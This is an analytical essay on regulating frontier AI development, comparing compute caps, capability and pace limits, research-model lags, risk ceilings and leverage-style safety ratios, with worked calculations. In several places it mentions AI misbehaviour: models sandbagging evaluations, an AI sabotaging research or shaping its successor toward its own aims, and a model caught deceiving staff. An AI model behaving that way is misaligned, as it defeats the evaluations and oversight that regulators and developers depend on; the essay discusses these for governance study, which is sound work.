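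A compute cap is harder to apply to models that share a base. Suppose the cap is 10^26 operations, and a developer uses 8 × 10^25 on a base model and 1 × 10^25 on each of three specialised versions. Each version complies with the cap because its total, including the base, is 9 × 10^25 operations, but the developer has used 1.1 × 10^26 overall. Casper and colleagues suggest regulating the developer or the whole family of models, but leave the details to others.

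A deeper problem is that a cap on training compute doesn't limit inference, the computing a model does when people use it. More inference can now also make a model more capable. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that works through a question before answering and does better when it has more time. The much smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet SB 1047 almost certainly would not have covered it.

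Ball and Ramakrishnan list other questions that a regulator would have to answer. Should compute wasted on a failed run count toward the cap? If models start to learn continually while in use, does all their computing count as training? If a model above the cap invents a better design for a smaller model, should some of the first model's compute count toward the smaller one's total? Each question has several reasonable answers, and developers will argue for whichever keeps them under the limit.

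### How a compute cap erodes

Even if everyone agreed on the count, a fixed cap would become looser over time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, then after t years a cap of C operations allows a model as capable as one that would have needed

C × g^t

operations when the cap began. If efficiency triples every year, the cap allows 27 times the effective compute after three years. If it rises sixfold every year, the cap allows 216 times as much.

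Estimates of the actual rate vary widely. Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months, with a range from 5 to 14 months. Over three years, effective compute would grow 6 times at the slow end and almost 150 times at the fast end. The estimate doesn't cover models like o1, which appeared after the data end.

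To keep a cap of 10^26 equally strict for three years, a regulator would have to lower it to 3.7 × 10^24 if efficiency tripled every year, or to 4.6 × 10^23 if it rose sixfold a year. If the regulator planned for tripling and efficiency rose sixfold a year, developers would end up with eight times the effective compute it intended. Casper and colleagues recommend reviewing thresholds every three or six months. With a yearly review, as in the Sanders and Casar bill, the effective limit could rise sixfold between reviews.

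Lowering the cap also subjects more companies to it, and cheaper chips make this worse because more people can afford large training runs. Keep the Future Human accepts that compute caps will become harder to maintain and that rules based on capability or risk may eventually have to replace them.

A fixed cap on training compute still slows development. In 2023, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* put the doubling time for training compute at 6 to 12 months. If compute quadruples and efficiency triples every year, effective compute grows twelvefold a year without a cap and threefold with one.

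### Hard caps and tradable permits

Keep the Future Human would cap inference as well as training. No more than 10^27 operations could go into producing a model's output, and no system could run faster than 10^20 operations a second. Developers would at first report good-faith estimates of these figures every quarter. Later, the chips themselves could enforce the limits, for example by requiring a new licence after a set number of operations. A government would need the cooperation of only the handful of companies that supply these chips. The speed limit would depend on what counts as one system, since a developer might claim that a thousand cooperating agents were a thousand separate systems.

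In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph proposes capping the industry's total compute for high-stakes training runs, with permits that developers can trade. Independent evaluations would determine how many permits each developer needs per unit of compute. For example, a developer with strong safeguards might need 0.8 permits per unit, and one with weak safeguards might need 1.25. With 50 permits each, the first could use 62.5 units and the second 40.

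Developers would then have a reason to improve their safeguards, which a plain compute cap doesn't give them. But the scheme would depend on evaluators' judgments of how dangerous each developer is, as well as on counting compute. If the evaluators wrongly gave both developers the lower rate, the industry could use 125 units instead of 102.5. Christoph also warns that developers might split training runs to stay below the size that requires permits.

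### How a developer divides its compute

A cap on individual training runs leaves developers free to use the rest of their chips for research, including efficiency research that makes the cap less effective. In August 2026, AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, proposed four options for American law, two of which would instead restrict what a developer does with all its chips.

The first option is a temporary pause. The government could require developers to use their compute only to serve outside customers, and to leave any spare chips idle. No developer could then train a frontier model. Developers might still stockpile training data for later, and their engineers could keep making existing models cheaper to run.

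The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill, by contrast, covers only systems above a certain size. A developer with very efficient methods might be able to keep improving smaller systems, unless these fell under the bill's separate restrictions on systems that could help create superintelligence.

AI Futures Project's second option would let training resume. Developers would have to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve customers and at least 25 percent for published safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for making models more capable. Auditors with the same access as a privileged employee would check how each developer used its chips. If penalties were harsh enough, protecting and interviewing whistleblowers might be sufficient.

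A developer could evade the 70 percent rule by having an outside company use the developer's models to generate training data and send it back. The developer could also train new models on its customers' conversations. AI Futures Project proposes that developers agree to do neither.

The 25 percent rule is harder to enforce, because a lot of research improves both safety and capability. AI Futures Project proposes making developers publish the results and most of the code. A developer that used its safety compute for capability research would then fund the work alone but share the benefits with its rivals. However, developers might keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, and would then learn less from the experiments about their real systems.

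AI Futures Project suggests starting with a safety share of about 5 percent, which would do little damage even if developers spent it all on capability. Auditors could allow a developer to withhold some material, such as code that would reveal a model's design. The government would raise the share to 25 percent once the rules were producing useful safety research. Even then, AI Futures Project assumes this research would advance capability as much as another 5 percent of compute would, which doubles the effective amount.

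A rule about shares also doesn't limit the total. Suppose a developer triples its chips in a year and efficiency triples too. The 5 percent it may use for capability research then provides nine times as much effective compute, and to offset the increase the regulator would have to cut the share to about 0.6 percent. AI Futures Project therefore wants the government to measure capability too and adjust the shares in response.

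Applying rules to whole companies avoids many disputes about which model an hour of computing belongs to. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest covering any company that spends more than a certain amount each year on AI research or on compute. Anthropic's framework for legislation similarly covers developers of very large models if their annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). These tests determine which companies must follow the rules but don't limit how much danger each company can create.

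### Measured capability and its pace

A cap on capability limits what a system can do, even if it took little compute to build. AI Futures Project suggests measuring capability with something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The group would prefer a version that focuses on risky abilities, such as automating AI research.

One reason is that a general index can hide a dangerous change. If the index is a plain average of ten tests, a developer could raise its model's hacking score by 27 points, let the other nine scores fall by 3 points each, and leave the index unchanged.

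A developer could also train a model to do badly on tests on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this. They could briefly train the model on the tested task to see what it can really do, and use other AI systems to search the company's research for signs of sandbagging. Keeping some test questions secret would make them harder to prepare for.

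Capability caps are also hard to time, because nobody can measure a model's capability before it exists. Amodei's proposed capability thresholds would apply to training as well as deployment, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. This would require tests during training, when Ball and Ramakrishnan think dangerous abilities will be hardest to assess. A capability cap doesn't loosen as efficiency improves, but a model that passed its tests can become more capable later with better tools or more time to work.

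To set its proposed limits on superintelligence, OpenAI would use a measure called perplexity, alongside other tests, as Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities that the model gave to the words that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that gives each correct word a 1 in 8 chance has a perplexity of 8. Better models have lower perplexity, so a cap on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

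OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Perplexity therefore fails to capture these improvements in models like o1, as training compute does. OpenAI has published figures for its own models, but it calculated them with internal code, so outsiders can't check them.

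A limit on pace would restrict how fast capability may rise. It is harder to enforce than a limit on the level of capability, because the regulator has to compare two uncertain measurements. Suppose each reading of an index could be off by about 2 points, and developers are allowed to gain 1 point a month. The difference between two readings could be off by almost 3 points, so readings taken a month apart would show little about whether a developer had complied. Over a year, the allowed gain is 12 points, and the same error matters much less.

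Outsiders can estimate the pace of development if a company gives them access. Anthropic invited the nonprofit METR to review its internal data and interview its staff. According to WPXI, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks around twice as fast as it had been a year earlier. A regulator could use an estimate like this to see that development is accelerating, but it would be much less useful for proving that a company had exceeded a limit on pace by 10 percent.

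### The models that do AI research

AI Futures Project's third option, an alternative to the compute shares, would let developers use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. If a model finished training in January, they could offer it to customers immediately but could not use it to help build its successors until October.

The 60 to 90 day wait in Amodei's proposed law is a shorter version of the same rule. According to ANI's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*, the wait would apply only to a significantly more capable model, so someone would have to decide which models qualify.

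Auditors could easily check when a model finished training, but checking its use is harder because they would have to look at the model's activity and decide whether it counted as AI research. AI Futures Project thinks they could learn to do this. It would like exceptions for testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop them if they made the rule too easy to evade. A developer might also keep training an old model and claim that it kept its original date, so the rule would have to treat a substantially retrained model as new.

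The lag has some advantages over a compute cap. The public would see new models before developers used them to speed up research. The lag would also postpone the point at which an AI could sabotage research or make the next model serve its own aims. It has its greatest effect when progress is fast. People who doubt that AI will greatly accelerate research would therefore expect the lag to impose little burden, and AI Futures Project hopes they could accept it too.

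A limit set at the frontier of nine months ago doesn't need updating each time efficiency improves, but the models it permits would keep getting stronger as the frontier advances. A fixed limit on the capability of research models would prevent this, though AI Futures Project thinks a single country could sustain such a limit only if it were fairly high.

### The hazard itself

The fourth option is a ceiling on risk, for example a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per company per month. The government would appoint several outside assessors and give them the same access as employees. Each would estimate the risk from a company's operations over a coming period, and the government would take a weighted average of these estimates, using the same weights for every company.

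A single assessor could decide the outcome. If three assessors with equal weight put the monthly risk at 0.2, 0.8 and 3.5 percent, the average is 1.5 percent. The company would be over the limit even though two of the three assessors put it below.

The 1 percent comes from the worked example behind Gan's scenario, in which an 18-month takeoff at full speed carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. AI Futures Project supposes that a risk ceiling could reduce this to about 40 percent while the United States stayed ahead of China. A 40 percent probability corresponds to a total hazard of 0.51. Split evenly among three companies over 18 months, that is about 0.0095 per company per month, or roughly 1 percent.

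A monthly ceiling doesn't limit the total risk, however. If the three companies each had a hazard of 0.01 a month for three years instead of 18 months, the probability of catastrophe would be 66 percent.

Assessors would learn little from experience about whether their estimates were right. A company with a monthly hazard of 0.01 has an 89 percent chance of going a year without a catastrophe. At 0.05, the chance is still 55 percent, so a year without one is only weak evidence for the lower figure. Assessors would also have little earlier work to build on, since METR's existing report on risks at frontier companies gives no numerical estimates.

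A risk ceiling rewards precautions that caps on compute, capability or pace do not. A developer could comply by choosing a design that is slower but easier to monitor, or by withdrawing a model that its staff had caught trying to deceive them. But it would have less reason to fund long-term safety research, because assessors look only at the near future. It might also satisfy the assessors while its security was still too weak to stop rivals from stealing its models.

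The ceiling also depends on the assessors' independence. Companies would press them for low estimates, and a government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked. AI Futures Project considers compute rules less vulnerable to such abuse. An auditor can show that a company used its chips for forbidden research, but proving that a risk estimate was biased is very hard.

Several American proposals would let the government act when it judges a model dangerous, without setting a ceiling. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes one draft. Anthropic shared another bill with lawmakers in October. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, it would allow the government to block a model only if the danger was foreseeable and imminent and involved over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or damage above $1 billion.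 The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt the model.

A risk ceiling requires a company to satisfy its assessors before it goes ahead, whereas Anthropic's bill lets the company go ahead unless the government persuades a judge to stop it. A steady hazard of 1 percent a month might never count as imminent, even though it adds up to about a 30 percent chance of catastrophe over three years.

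AI Futures Project would introduce its options roughly in order of difficulty. A pause needs almost no preparation, while a risk ceiling needs competent assessors and a government willing to rely on them. The group is confident that strict limits should begin by the time AI can fully automate software engineering. Its members' median forecasts for that milestone range from 2027 to 2030. Before the limits begin, it recommends a trial in which developers devote 5 to 20 percent of their compute to published safety research, so that they and their auditors can work out what to publish.

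## Tying capability to safety capacity: limits modelled on a leverage ratio

A plain cap on compute or capability applies equally to careful and careless developers. A leverage-style constraint lets a developer build more capable systems once it has the safety capacity to match, which gives developers a reason to invest in safety. The hard part is deciding how much safety is enough at each level of capability.

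The idea predates the 2026 proposals. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) urged researchers to improve what they called a safety-capabilities ratio, so that safety improves by more than it would have anyway. They meant the ratio for individual research projects and did not say what it should be.

Carlsmith, in a series of essays on how to make advanced AI act as people intend, compares a developer's capability frontier with its safety range. The frontier is the most powerful system the developer has built or released so far, and the safety range is the most powerful system it could build or release safely. A developer avoids disaster by keeping its frontier inside its range. Safety research extends the range, but the developer must also know where the range ends and be willing to stop there.

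### How much safety each level requires

The hazard formula in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* gives one way to find the end of the range. If F is a system's capability and S is the stock of safety knowledge, Gan writes the monthly state hazard as

h(F)e^(−S)

where h(F) is what the hazard would be with no safety knowledge at all. To keep the hazard at or below a ceiling c, a developer needs h(F)e^(−S) ≤ c, which rearranges to

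S ≥ ln[h(F)/c]

In Gan's scenario, h(F) is 0.00235 a month at F = 0 and 2.82 at F = 1, and the ceiling for three companies together is 0.0492. The calculation below simplifies his scenario in two ways: it joins the two hazards with an exponential curve, and it leaves out step hazard. The curve is then h(F) = 0.00235e^(7.09F), and the requirement becomes

S ≥ 7.09F − 3.04

Below a capability (F) of about 0.43, the limit requires no safety knowledge (S), because even a developer with none stays under the ceiling. At F = 0.5 it requires S = 0.5, and at F = 1 it requires S = 4.05, which is enough to divide the hazard by 57.

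A constant ratio of S to F can't match this line. The table shows the hazard under two such ratios, one correct at F = 0.5 and the other at F = 1.

| Capability F | Monthly hazard with no safety knowledge | S needed to meet the ceiling | Hazard if S = 1.01F | Hazard if S = 4.05F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.014 | 0 | 0.011 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 | 0.081 | 0.50 | 0.049 | 0.011 |
| 0.75 | 0.48 | 2.28 | 0.23 | 0.023 |
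| 1 | 2.82 | 4.05 | 1.03 | 0.049 |

Suppose a regulator sets the ratio halfway through, using what it has learned from the systems of that time, and never changes it. At F = 1 the hazard is then 21 times the ceiling, which means a 64 percent chance of catastrophe within a month. If the regulator instead sets the ratio for the most capable systems, developers at F = 0.5 must have four times as much safety knowledge as they need to meet the ceiling.

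A better rule would set no safety requirement up to a capability of 0.43 and then require a fixed amount of extra safety for each step beyond it. In this example, every 0.1 of capability doubles the hazard, so it requires about 0.7 more S. In general, S has to rise with F at the rate h′(F)/h(F), the proportional increase in hazard per unit of capability. This rate is constant only if hazard grows exponentially, and it rises if hazard grows faster than that at high capability.

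A constant ratio does work if we choose the units differently. Let e^S be the developer's protection, the number by which its safety knowledge divides the hazard. The ceiling then requires h(F)/e^S to be at most c, which has the same form as a limit on the ratio of a bank's exposure to its capital. This is still the risk ceiling written another way, so to apply it a regulator would have to know the hazard curve and the amount of protection, and it can't observe either one.

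Mistakes about S also become more dangerous as capability grows. If a developer at F = 0.5 has a fifth less safety knowledge than it reports, its hazard is about 10 percent above the ceiling. At F = 1, the same percentage shortfall puts the hazard at more than twice the ceiling.

### Mehta's safety buffers

Most practical designs replace h(F) and S with things a regulator can count. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) describes one of the most detailed designs, which covers the AI systems that developers use inside their own companies. It requires stronger safeguards for AI that could do more damage, much as Basel III requires more capital from banks with riskier assets.

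Effective compute-at-risk, or ECAR, estimates how much damage a misbehaving system could do:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is training compute. A is the system's autonomy, on a scale from 0 to 1 where 1 is the most autonomous system in the industry. R is the system's reach, on a similar scale where 1 is the most widely deployed system.

Cumulative red-team hours, or CRTH, measure how thoroughly experts have attacked the system to find its weaknesses. Mehta discounts hours from testers who depend on the developer or have limited access:

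CRTH = Σ (hours × independence × access)

Finally, the alignment robustness score (ARS) measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how consistently the system refuses harmful requests, follows its rules and uses its tools with restraint when testers pressure it.

Mehta considers Model X, an imaginary research agent used by about 400 of its developer's own researchers. Training it took 3 × 10^26 operations, and the best estimates of its autonomy and reach are 0.70 and 0.15, which give an ECAR of 3.15 × 10^25. But the developer has only partly disclosed which tools the agent can use, so the true values could be as high as 0.85 and 0.25. Mehta uses these high values, which raise ECAR to 6.4 × 10^25, above the 5 × 10^25 threshold for the strictest tier. A developer that hides information therefore faces stricter rules. Revealing the exact tool access would not quite be enough to move Model X out of this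 tier, because even with autonomy settled at 0.70, ECAR would be 5.25 × 10^25 until the developer also narrowed the estimate of reach.

The strictest tier requires 1,000 weighted hours of testing. Model X has had 1,680 hours, but they count for only 588:

| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractors | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
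| A national AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |

Model X also scores 0.62 for robustness, below the required 0.75. The developer must therefore cut most of the model's network access, stop it from writing to the software pipeline that feeds the company's products, give it no new users or tools, and arrange more independent testing. Mehta stresses that all the thresholds are illustrative.

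These restrictions take effect quickly and limit what Model X may do, but they don't stop the developer from training a more capable successor. To limit capability itself, a regulator would have to add a rule against starting the next training run while the current system falls short.

The testing requirement might also be easy to meet. Model X needs another 412 weighted hours, which the developer's own team could supply with about 1,370 ordinary hours, or less than four weeks of work for ten people. Testing finds problems but doesn't fix them, so a developer could meet this requirement without making the system safer. The developer would still have to raise the robustness score, which depends on how the system behaves.

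Another weakness is that Mehta measures autonomy and reach relative to the rest of the industry. If every developer's systems became twice as autonomous, their scores would all stay the same. An older system that hadn't changed would have its autonomy score fall from, say, 0.70 to 0.35, and its ECAR would halve. Relative scores are reasonable for deciding which systems deserve the most attention, but the risk of catastrophe depends on a system's absolute capabilities.

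Mehta would also tighten requirements when the whole industry is advancing quickly and relax them when progress slows. A Capability Surge Index would track how fast the combined ECAR of the most important developers' systems was growing. The government's coordinator would also consider scores on standard agent tests and whether any system had crossed a danger threshold announced in advance. The coordinator would have to respond publicly to the index but could decide how much to change the requirements. The index would cover a few weeks to a few quarters, but a dangerous test result could trigger stricter rules immediately.

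Step hazard is a good reason to tighten the limit during a surge. At full speed in Gan's scenario, step hazard equals state hazard, so the total hazard is twice the value used in the simplified calculation. A developer at F = 1 then needs an S of about 4.74 instead of 4.05.

Relaxing the requirement during a lull is harder to justify. When progress stops, step hazard disappears, but the systems already in use are as dangerous as before. In this example, the requirement could fall only from 4.74 to 4.05. Mehta's main argument for relaxing it is that rules that visibly loosen in quiet periods are more likely to survive a change of government.

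### Minimum shares of compute for safety

A simpler rule would require developers to spend a minimum share of their compute on safety research. The AI Futures Project proposes a floor of 25 percent, and Gan, in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, notes that Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. These would be large changes. Gan cites figures showing that Anthropic put about 6 percent of its research compute into safety during one week of 2026.

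A leverage ratio limits capability according to how much safety knowledge a developer already has, while a minimum safety share only affects how fast that knowledge grows. The difference matters when capability grows quickly. In Gan's scenario, raising the safety share from 5 to 25 percent speeds up learning by only 62 percent, because half of the learning needs no dedicated compute and the rest has diminishing returns. Safety knowledge (S) then grows by about 0.14 a month. Since the ceiling requires 7.09 units of S per unit of capability (F), this supports a rise in capability of about 0.02 a month. At full speed, capability covers the upper half of its range in the last three months, more than eight times faster than this growth in safety knowledge can support. A developer could therefore comply with the 25 percent rule throughout and still exceed the ceiling, unless it had built up a large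 reserve of safety knowledge beforehand.

If a developer has to put more chips into safety research, it can take them from those that serve customers or from capability research. Gan compares the two options by how much hazard each removes per unit of service that customers lose.

Moving chips from serving customers to safety research reduces services immediately but doesn't delay any new system. Moving them from capability research instead leaves current customers unaffected and slows progress. Safety knowledge then has more time to build up before each level of capability arrives, although the developer also spends longer at each level, which adds state hazard. Gan compares the two options for a developer with 50 percent of its compute in capability research, 15 percent in safety and 35 percent serving customers. Moving one more percentage point from capability research to safety delays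 the end of the takeoff period by about three days and removes 25 percent more hazard than moving a point from customers.

The delay also hurts customers, who get better systems later and wait longer for the chips that capability research will free when the takeoff is over. If customers can eventually use all those chips, they lose a lot from the delay, so it is better to take the compute from them now. If they can't use any of those chips, it is better to take the compute from capability research. The two sources are equally good when customers will end up with 63.5 percent of all compute.

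This threshold depends heavily on how developers use their compute today. If more than 64 percent of it goes to capability research, Gan finds that the extra safety compute should come from that research, no matter how much compute customers could use later. Anthropic's accounts suggest that at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. But this includes free users and internal use, so the share for capability research could still be below 64 percent.

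The answer also depends on how productive safety research is. If it is less than about a sixth as productive as Gan assumes, slowing capability research reduces hazard less than taking compute from customers does, because the developer spends longer with dangerous systems and learns too little in the extra time to make up for it.

A rule that sets only the share of compute for safety lets the developer choose whether to take those chips from customers or from capability research. A developer in a close race would probably take them from customers to avoid falling behind. The AI Futures Project's proposal prevents this by also reserving 70 percent of compute for customers, so nearly all the chips for safety come from capability research.

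A fixed safety share of compute is also wasteful if safety knowledge is more valuable early on. Early research protects against all the hazard that follows, and customers lose less because the developer has fewer chips and weaker models to offer them at that stage. In Gan's scenario, a developer that keeps its safety share at 14.8 percent throughout, taking the extra compute from customers, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent. For the same loss of services, it could start with more than a third of its compute in safety research and cut the share steadily to 5 percent by the middle of the capability range. The regulator in Gan's scenario uses this schedule to lower the probability to the 51 percent mentioned earlier.

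A leverage-style constraint might not encourage this. In the simplified example, it requires no safety knowledge below F = 0.43, so a short-sighted developer could put off the work until late. A minimum share in the early stages, followed by a required stock of safety knowledge later, would combine the advantages of both rules.

### Conditional commitments by companies

AI companies have already tried a version of this limit on themselves. Under a conditional commitment, a company promises that if its systems reach a certain capability, it will have certain safeguards in place before going further. This works like a leverage limit, except that the required safeguards increase at set capability thresholds rather than continuously.

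Steps are easier to check, but the company must set the safeguards for each step to suit the most capable system that step allows. Suppose one set of safeguards covers systems from F = 0.5 to F = 0.7. To stay under the ceiling at F = 0.7, the company needs an S of 1.92 when it enters the band, almost four times what a system at F = 0.5 requires. If its safeguards are only just sufficient at F = 0.5, the hazard at F = 0.7 will be about four times the ceiling.

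Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, included commitments to pause or halt development. According to Mehta, the version that took effect in February 2026 replaced them with safety roadmaps and risk reports. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

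The change shows that a ratio is weak when the company bound by it can also rewrite it. A promise to stop is easy to keep while a company's safeguards are ahead of its systems. The company has most reason to drop the promise once its systems get ahead, because stopping then means losing ground to rivals. Anthropic's 14-day wait and delayed training run are voluntary too, so it could also drop them. A law like the one Amodei proposes would remove that option.

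OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026 also tied development to safety, but only after its safeguards had failed. A rule could set the condition in advance by requiring a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the planned system will be safe enough, before a training run starts. This suits AI better than a fixed formula because a developer can include any safeguard that works. But somebody has to judge the argument, and the developer has to make it before the system exists.

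Companies have also promised resources for safety work. In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to research on aligning superintelligence. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites a report that OpenAI broke the pledge, and notes that it disbanded the team responsible for the research in 2024. Even a company that kept such a pledge might soon be using only a small share of its compute for safety. If its compute doubled every six months, 20 percent of its original stock would be only 1.25 percent of its stock two years later.

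### Safety on paper

A company that is allowed to grow because it spends on safety has a reason to count as much of its spending as possible as safety. Suppose a developer uses 50 percent of its compute for capability research and 5 percent for safety, a ratio of ten to one. If it relabels a tenth of its capability research as safety research, the figures become 45 and 10 percent, and the ratio falls to 4.5 to one even though the research itself is the same.

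Schools have done something similar. Holland, Hughes and Knittel (2009) cite a study which found that Florida schools became more likely to reclassify weaker students as disabled once they had to give standardised tests. The reclassified students were exempt from the tests, so average results could improve without anybody learning more.

Mehta's remedy is to publish tables for scoring a system's autonomy and reach, so that any two trained people would give it the same score. Developers would report their own figures next to the standard ones, and outside auditors could penalise false reports. This should work for questions such as whether an agent can send emails, but it is less useful for deciding whether a research project is about safety or capability.

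Safety research can also raise a model's capability, a side effect that Hendrycks and Mazeika call a capabilities externality. Training a model on people's preferences can make it better behaved, but it can also make it smarter, because users prefer smarter models. Making a model more truthful can mean making it more honest, or just making it right more often, which is a gain in general capability. Capability gains can also improve safety, since models that can plan further ahead might be more careful to avoid irreversible actions.

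The simplified hazard formula shows when such research is worthwhile. A project that raises S by ΔS and F by ΔF lowers the hazard only if

ΔS > 7.09 × ΔF

Suppose a developer starts with F and S both at 0.5, and a project adds 0.2 to S and 0.05 to F. The hazard rises by 17 percent, but the developer seems safer because the ratio of S to F rises from 1 to about 1.27. A regulator that rewards improvements in the ratio would reward this project.

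Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore want researchers to measure how each method affects general capability as well as safety. They show that this is possible for anomaly detection, which means noticing when a model's input is unlike its training data. More accurate image models are generally better at detecting anomalies, but some methods improve detection without making the model much more accurate. A regulator could give full credit only for methods like these. Few kinds of safety work have such a clear measure, though, and tests on today's models might miss a benefit to later ones.

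Uncertainty about these side effects can leave the probability of catastrophe much higher than necessary. Gan tests how well a regulator could do if it had to fix the shares of compute without knowing which of 13 versions of how safety research works was true. In the ten versions where safety research doesn't advance capability, the best fixed rule leaves the probability of catastrophe within 0.15 percentage points of what a fully informed regulator could achieve. When safety research may also advance capability, the difference can be 5.9 points if customers can eventually use all the compute that capability research frees. In the versions where it does advance capability, safety work delays new systems less and burdens customers less than the regulator expects, so the regulator could have required more of it.

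The limit could also create a deadlock. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose a race to AGI, but they describe its supporters' argument that researchers may need more capable systems before they can make much progress on safety, because results from weak models may not apply to strong ones and strong models could do some of the research themselves. If so, a developer at its limit might be unable to raise S without first raising F, which the limit forbids. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue, however, that safety researchers can work on plenty of neglected problems with existing systems and leave advancing capability to others.

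A regulator could avoid the deadlock by letting developers train a stronger system for study and keep it isolated until they have learned enough to release it. This would reduce state hazard, because the system would have few chances to act, but it wouldn't remove the danger of training it. Mehta recognises a similar problem. An isolated system would otherwise have an ECAR close to zero, so he sets a minimum reach score for highly capable systems.

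**Ineffective safety research.** Even honest safety research may achieve little. If it is half as productive as a regulator thinks, a developer that devotes 25 percent of its compute to safety gains protection at half the expected rate, but an auditor who counts chips still finds full compliance. A bank can calculate its capital by subtracting what it owes from what it owns, but no such calculation exists for safety knowledge. A developer may discover only after a failure that a method it relied on doesn't work.

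A regulator could respond by ignoring spending and counting only results, such as how often independent testers get past a system's safeguards. Developers would then have a reason to choose productive research, but also a reason to train their systems to pass the tests. As with a risk ceiling, they would have less reason to fund long-term research.

### Growth on both sides

The ratio of capability to safety capacity can stay constant while danger grows. Economists have studied the same weakness in intensity standards, which limit pollution per unit of output. Holland and colleagues, for example, examine low carbon fuel standards, which limit the average carbon emissions per unit of energy in the fuel companies sell.

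Suppose a company sells 100 units of petrol, each emitting 10 kilograms of carbon, for total emissions of 1,000 kilograms. A new standard allows an average of 9 kilograms per unit. The company could comply by selling 90 units of petrol and 30 units of ethanol, which emits 6 kilograms per unit. Its average would fall to 9 kilograms, but its total emissions would rise to 1,080. The standard works like a tax on petrol combined with a subsidy for ethanol, although an efficient policy would tax both because both emit carbon.

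Holland and colleagues simulate the American fuel market and find that total emissions are unlikely to rise. In one case, a 10 percent cut in carbon intensity lowers emissions by 45 percent. The bigger problem is that avoiding a tonne of emissions costs between $307 and $2,272 under the standard, compared with $60 to $868 under the cheapest policy that achieves the same reduction.

They argue that their analysis applies to any policy that regulates a rate but is meant to control a level. A leverage-style constraint on AI is often such a policy. If S and F both double from 0.5 to 1, their ratio stays the same but the hazard rises about 21-fold. A limit on hazard per dollar of revenue would fail similarly. A developer allowed a hazard of 0.01 a month for every $100 billion of annual revenue could triple its hazard by tripling its revenue.

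Producing more ethanol adds carbon, but doing more safety research lowers the hazard, at least if it doesn't also raise capability, so subsidising the research can be a good idea. The danger comes from the extra capability that a developer is allowed to build in return for doing it.

Holland and colleagues solve the fuel problem by dividing a company's emissions by its past energy sales, which it can no longer change. The company in the example would divide its emissions by 100 units however much it now sold, so the ratio would cap its total emissions at 900 kilograms. An AI regulator could do the same by dividing a developer's hazard by its 2026 revenue, but it would still need to estimate the hazard. If it could measure only spending, test results and capability, it could keep a ratio between them, add an absolute limit on capability, and raise that limit only after checking that the ratio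 had kept the danger down so far.

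## What a limit does to risk over time

A leverage-style limit sets how much safety knowledge a developer needs before it builds a more capable system. Gaining that knowledge takes time, and the systems that already exist stay dangerous in the meantime. So slowing down usually lowers the overall risk only if what developers learn in the extra months reduces risk by more than the existing systems add to it.

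### Danger per month and danger per step

Suppose a developer has to pass through ten levels of capability and spends a month at each. Every month carries a state hazard of 0.01 and every step up carries a step hazard of 0.01. The total hazard is 0.2, which means an 18 percent chance of catastrophe. If the developer spends two months at each level, the summed state hazard doubles from 0.1 to 0.2 and the summed step hazard stays at 0.1. The total rises to 0.3, or a 26 percent chance. To bring the total back to 0.2, the developer must use the extra time to cut both hazards by a third on average.

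The same sum for a continuous scale of capability, before any safety research, is

H = ∫ h(F) × t′(F) dF + ∫ k(F) dF

Here h(F) is the monthly state hazard at capability F, t′(F) is the months spent per unit of capability, and k(F) is the step hazard per unit. Speed appears only in the first integral, so a slower path increases that integral and does not change the second.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) uses this kind of accounting to question whether slower technological progress is generally safer. People already live with dangerous technologies such as nuclear weapons, and stagnation leaves them exposed for longer, though many earlier models treat it as perfectly safe. Progress can bring protective technologies sooner, and it makes people richer and so more willing to pay for safety. The paper concludes that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically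 above zero and may be high.

This argument against limits on AI is weaker than it may seem. In the 2024 version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider speeding up every kind of technology together. A cap on frontier AI slows one technology while other research, such as work on vaccines, continues. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that a delay leaves people exposed for longer to dangers that AI might have ended. But if those dangers come to 0.1 percent a year, a year's delay adds very little risk.

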